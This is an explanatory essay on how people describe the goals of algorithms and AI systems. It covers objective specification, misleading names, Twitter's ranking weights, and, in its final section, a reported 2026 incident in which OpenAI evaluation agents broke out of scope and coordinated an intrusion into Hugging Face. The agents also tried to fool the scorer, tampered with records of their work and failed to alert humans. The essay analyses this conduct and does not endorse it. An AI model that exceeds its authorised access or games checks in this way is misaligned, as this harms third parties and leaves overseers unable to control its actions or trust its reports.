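Specialists don't agree on how to describe such a program's purpose. To a modeller, the objective is the function she chose, and it is hers rather than the program's. Reinforcement learning textbooks describe the goal as the agent's, and Gershman would also let the agent choose it. Philosophers tend to speak of functions, in the sense of purposes, and disagree about where these come from.

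*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that an AI system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict the next word. The rival, etiological view ties function to a history of selection, so the chatbot's function would depend on what its training favoured.

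One objection is that engineers can't give functions to parts of a network that they don't understand. The abstract gives Roman concrete as a counterexample. It is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming plates is the minerals' function because that is how they contribute to what the Romans wanted. By the same reasoning, part of a network has a function if it contributes to what people use the network for.

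This fits everyday speech well. Someone who asks what a chatbot is for wants to know what people do with it, and "predicting the next word" is a poor answer. But a deployment function depends on whose use we mean. If a fraudster tries to use the chatbot to write scam emails, the part of the network that produces refusals works properly for the company but malfunctions for the fraudster. Knowing what something is for also doesn't tell us what it will do, because it may fail to serve that purpose.

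The everyday phrase "programmed to" misdescribes how SmartCredit came about, because nobody wrote a line of code that gives Lucie 550. But it correctly implies that people set the system up and could have set it up differently. "The algorithm wants" leaves those people out, and whether it is otherwise accurate depends on what happens inside the program.

### What people believe about algorithms and minds

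In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues reported that 25 of the 40 Facebook users they interviewed did not know that an algorithm selected the posts in their News Feed. Some had noticed that a friend's posts were missing and concluded that the friend was leaving them out. They attributed the program's output to the wrong person's purpose. A 2016 paper by Eslami's group, also based on 40 users, described ten "folk theories" of how the feed worked. One theory, which is roughly right, was that Facebook shows users more posts from the people they interact with most. Neither sample was representative, and far more people must know about such algorithms now.

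Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) asked more directly whether people attribute goals to a robot. About a hundred people looked at 34 short picture stories about iCub, a child-sized robot. For each story, they moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of the robot's behaviour and one that mentioned what it wanted or believed. On average they leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation, though for some stories they favoured the other.

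Surveys about chatbots have mostly been about consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) had 300 American adults rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. 67% gave a rating above 1, allowing at least some possibility that it was. People who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues ran a nationally representative US survey in 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. In 2023, one adult in five said that some AI systems were already sentient.

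The 67% figure includes anyone who chose an answer above the bottom of the scale, so it shows open-mindedness more than belief. Experience is also separate from goals, since a person can think that a chess computer is trying to win and that it feels nothing. These surveys therefore show little about what people mean when they say that an algorithm wants something. People can say this without having a theory about the algorithm's mind, just as they can say that a car doesn't want to start.

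### Specifying, training and commanding

Engineers can try to control a system by specifying an objective, training the system on it, and giving the finished system commands. People who have watched engineers specify an objective describe the process as messier than it sounds, and less like the work of one person with a clear aim.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, during which one of them worked there as a data scientist and conducted more than 50 interviews. One project was for a firm they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The objective then changed several times:

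1. The staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom the dealer could finance. Since dealers have different rules, the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to say yes.
2. Few dealers shared data on whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions.
3. CarCorp had approximate scores for only about a tenth of its leads, so the team would have to predict the rest. Market research, along with some word of mouth in the trade, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The task became sorting people into those above 500 and those below.

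The project failed. Many of the known scores came as ranges, and a large number of people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which includes the cutoff of 500. At best, the models separated these people slightly better than a coin toss would. The data scientist blamed the data. A business analyst thought his colleagues had expected "magic", and said that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset captures. Passi and Barocas notice that he was explaining why it is hard to tell which side of 500 somebody is on, and he no longer mentioned how hard it is to say what makes a good lead.

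The change of objective would have affected people such as a man with a score of 480 whom only one dealer would have accepted. CarCorp would send his details to that dealer under the matching objective, but might send them to nobody under the later one. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching is simply fairer, because a program that learns from dealers' past decisions also learns their biases. The team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended far more on the available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business.

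If whoever sets the objective controls the system, it is hard to say who controlled the one at CarCorp. The managers wanted loyal dealers, the analysts supplied the threshold, and the dealers shaped the objective by withholding their data.

*The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021), an anthropology dissertation based on nearly two years of fieldwork, describes a meeting at a machine-learning laboratory in New York where the team was choosing a product to demonstrate a new technique. A senior researcher remarked that "your objective function is subjective". He meant it as practical advice that the more fully you describe your objective, the easier it is to automate everything else. Moss argues that the objective function is both the code in which such researchers state their goal and a way for them to present their pursuit of that goal as objective. He also makes the much larger claim that machine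 learning preserves the power of courts, hospitals and banks. CarCorp illustrates the smaller claim, because the cut-off of 500 in a program looks like a finding, and a reader of the code would not guess that it came partly from trade gossip.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that a value can enter a specification as the objective or as a constraint, with very different results. Suppose a city requires a developer to include 20 cheap flats in a new tower. A developer who maximises profit will usually include exactly 20, while an agency that maximises the number of cheap flats within a budget will build as many as it can afford. Car makers blur this difference when they advertise that they aim to build the safest cars, since a car designed only to maximise safety would never move.

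A value can also be missing. In another of their examples, a shirt company picks the supplier with the cheapest cloth, and the supplier's factory turns out to be dangerous. The omission was careless if the person who set up the problem didn't know about the danger, and deliberate if he did. Anyone who wants to assign blame has to ask what people knew. Laufer and colleagues stress that nobody can tell from the optimisation problem alone whether the omission was careless or deliberate, because the mathematics is the same in both cases.

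Training and commanding can each fail even when the specification is good. Training can teach behaviour that matches what was intended only during training, as it did in CoinRun. A command works only if the system interprets it as the speaker meant it and then acts on it. Everyday speech doesn't distinguish between them. If a company says it "told" its chatbot to be polite, it may have rewarded polite answers in training, or it may have typed "be polite" into the instructions. The company can edit the instructions in a minute, but changing what the chatbot learned takes more training.

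### Names that mislead specialists

In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about what he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it had to do with understanding. He thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have been called Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

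Alex Turner revived the complaint in 2024 and applied it to words such as "reward" and "agent". "Reward" suggests something the recipient enjoys, and "agent" suggests something that acts for reasons, even when no one has looked inside the system to check. If we apply McDermott's test and use neutral names, "The agent learns to maximise its reward" becomes "Procedure 12 changes the policy so that number 7 comes out higher". The second sentence describes the same training but gives no reason to think that the policy wants number 7.

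Philosophers can make the same mistake. In their sketch of SmartCredit's training, Cappelen and Dever write that the program responds to a bad score by "trying to redesign its neural network", but the training procedure makes those changes, not the program.

Modest names can mislead too. "Text predictor" is accurate about the first stage of a language model's training, but Powell wrongly concluded from such a description that neural networks cannot plan. Some ambitious names are fair. Melanie Mitchell, who took up McDermott's complaint in 2021, quotes a developer of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as saying that it "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning and used the estimate to choose moves, so the phrase reasonably described a number inside the program.

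### Does a recommender want engagement?

People often say that a social network's algorithm wants to keep them scrolling. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that ranked posts for its users, so outsiders could check this claim against the code. A neural network predicted how likely the user was to take each of about ten actions. The program then multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added the results. The table applies three of the published weights to two invented posts.

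| Predicted action | Weight | A friend's holiday photo | An insult about a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 4% |
| Negative feedback, such as "show less often" | −74 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Score | | 0.235 | 0.417 |

The insult ranks higher, because replies count for 27 times as much as likes.

The network's training objective was accurate prediction, so training would have corrected overestimates of engagement as well as underestimates. But the running system also computed the weighted sum and used it to choose posts. Unlike the program that returns 1.6x, it had a represented objective, which was engagement. So "the algorithm wants engagement" is closer to the truth here than "the algorithm only predicts". It is still an overstatement, because the program scored one post at a time and did not plan ahead, for example to make the user angrier by the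 following week.

"Programmed to" is exactly right here, because people had put the weights into the program as numbers. If they had cut the weight of a reply to 5, the photo would have come first, at 0.15 against 0.08, without any retraining. Twitter said it adjusted the weights periodically to improve its own measures of the platform's performance. A company that watches its usage figures and changes the weights when those figures fall is an optimising system in Flint's sense, and the software is one part of that system. "Twitter wants engagement" was therefore a good description of the company, but engagement need not have been what users wanted. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose with the most recent posts from the accounts each user followed, and found that users did not prefer the algorithm's choice of political posts.

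Recommenders that learn from reward over a longer period are harder to judge. In 2019 researchers at Google described one for YouTube that they had trained with a version of REINFORCE. If today's recommendation affects what somebody watches later, such training can favour recommendations that change the viewer's habits, even if no engineer intended this. Judging whether such a system wants anything would require evidence about its internals, not just the name of its reward.

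### Glitches, disobedience and going rogue

Everyday words for unintended behaviour imply things about the system they describe. A glitch is a passing fault in a machine that otherwise works as its makers intended. A system disobeys only if it was given an instruction it could have followed. To go rogue, it must have been under somebody's authority and now be pursuing its own aims.

None of these words fits the delivery robot that left a parcel by the bins. Its planner worked perfectly, it did what the dispatcher had asked, and it had looked for doormats ever since its training. The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs was not faulty either, since it predicted cost well. Calling either case a glitch does some harm, because it suggests that somebody can fix the problem by removing a bug, without changing the objective. Better terms are "goal misgeneralisation" for the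 robot and "misspecification" for the algorithm.

But both specialist terms concern how a system came to have an unwanted tendency. When people say "it disobeyed", they mean that the system had registered an instruction and acted against it. Neither term indicates whether this happened, which was important to know in the summer of 2026.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,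 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

Descriptions of the event varied a good deal. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) used the neutral phrase "security incident during model evaluation". A week later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called the attack "accidental" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By late August, Fortune was calling it a "rogue AI incident" in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had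 "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

The agents' apparent goals are more complicated. Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
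| Shared resources or access in general | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, but the main one was information about the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the sorting, the investigators had no time to check it carefully, and some copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents trying to look up solutions, which it calls a primary driver.

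Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by a shortcut. They were interested in the scorer because they had read about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. For many of them that was impossible, because their tasks had no such solution, so they looked for a way to fool the check. OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no such check, so the effort did not improve their scores.

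OpenAI describes this as reasoning about the grader "in order to maximize reward". The phrase fits poorly, because reward is given in training and this was a test. The agents acted on a false belief about how somebody would score them. At most, a habit of working for a score had carried over from training.

Agents ran risky experiments that could have ruined their own attempts, to get information for the others. One wrote that its task had been an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A reader of an investigator's post on Planned Obsolescence offered the simpler explanation that the system was "trying very hard to complete the task", but that doesn't easily explain why agents would risk their own attempts to help others. Some of these agents had little to lose, however. One that was considering such an experiment reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near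 zero".

OpenAI tentatively traces the behaviour to two things that happened in training. First, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, elaborate cheating became more common and then earned reward, which is misspecification. Second, OpenAI thinks agents learned to cooperate in settings where it had allowed cooperation, and then cooperated in settings where OpenAI had not allowed it, which resembles goal misgeneralisation.

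| Wording | Objective it refers to | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| "Just completing a task" (Fortune, July) | The agents' assigned goal | On whoever set the task |
| "Accidental attack" (Willison) | OpenAI's intended objective, which included no attack | On OpenAI, for carelessness at most |
| "Rogue AI incident" (Fortune, August) | Unnamed goals of the agents' own | Mainly on the agents |
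| "Misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" (OpenAI) | The assigned goal, which the agents departed from | On the models, and so on those who trained them |
| "In order to maximize reward" (OpenAI) | A represented objective, in the vocabulary of training | On whoever chose the reward |
| "Primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (Wijk and colleagues) | An objective fitted to the agents' written reasoning | Leaves the question open |
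| "Missed and failed to act on several warning signs" (Axios) | None | On OpenAI |

"Just completing a task" now looks like the least accurate description. The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness, so breaking into another company was not part of the task. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often recognised this. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that other agents were carrying out the attack, and decided to continue.

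Two plain words describe this case more accurately than the specialist terms. "Disobedience" fits because the agents had registered an instruction and acted against it. "Cheating" fits better than "reward hacking" because, to pass a test, the agents broke a rule they knew about, and they got no reward for it.

The word "rogue" is partly accurate for these agents. They left their tasks, took up goals from one another, and never alerted a human, although a few considered it. But some refused to take part, and the agents were presumably not rebelling against their makers. The investigators found that when agents tampered with records of their work, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and that they reasoned about hiding from people only rarely and weakly.

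OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true, but it does little to establish who is to blame, because people can be responsible for things they don't control, as the dog's owner is. OpenAI chose to run these tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it used on many of its training runs. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company therefore had several ways to control the agents that didn't depend on the training objective. The Axios wording is the most useful of the seven on responsibility, and it includes no claim about what the agents wanted.

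The agents' motives matter more for preventing another such incident. Hiding the answers better would have helped a lot if the agents had only wanted answers, but many were trying to satisfy a check on tasks that nobody could complete. It therefore makes more sense to give them an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or giving up.
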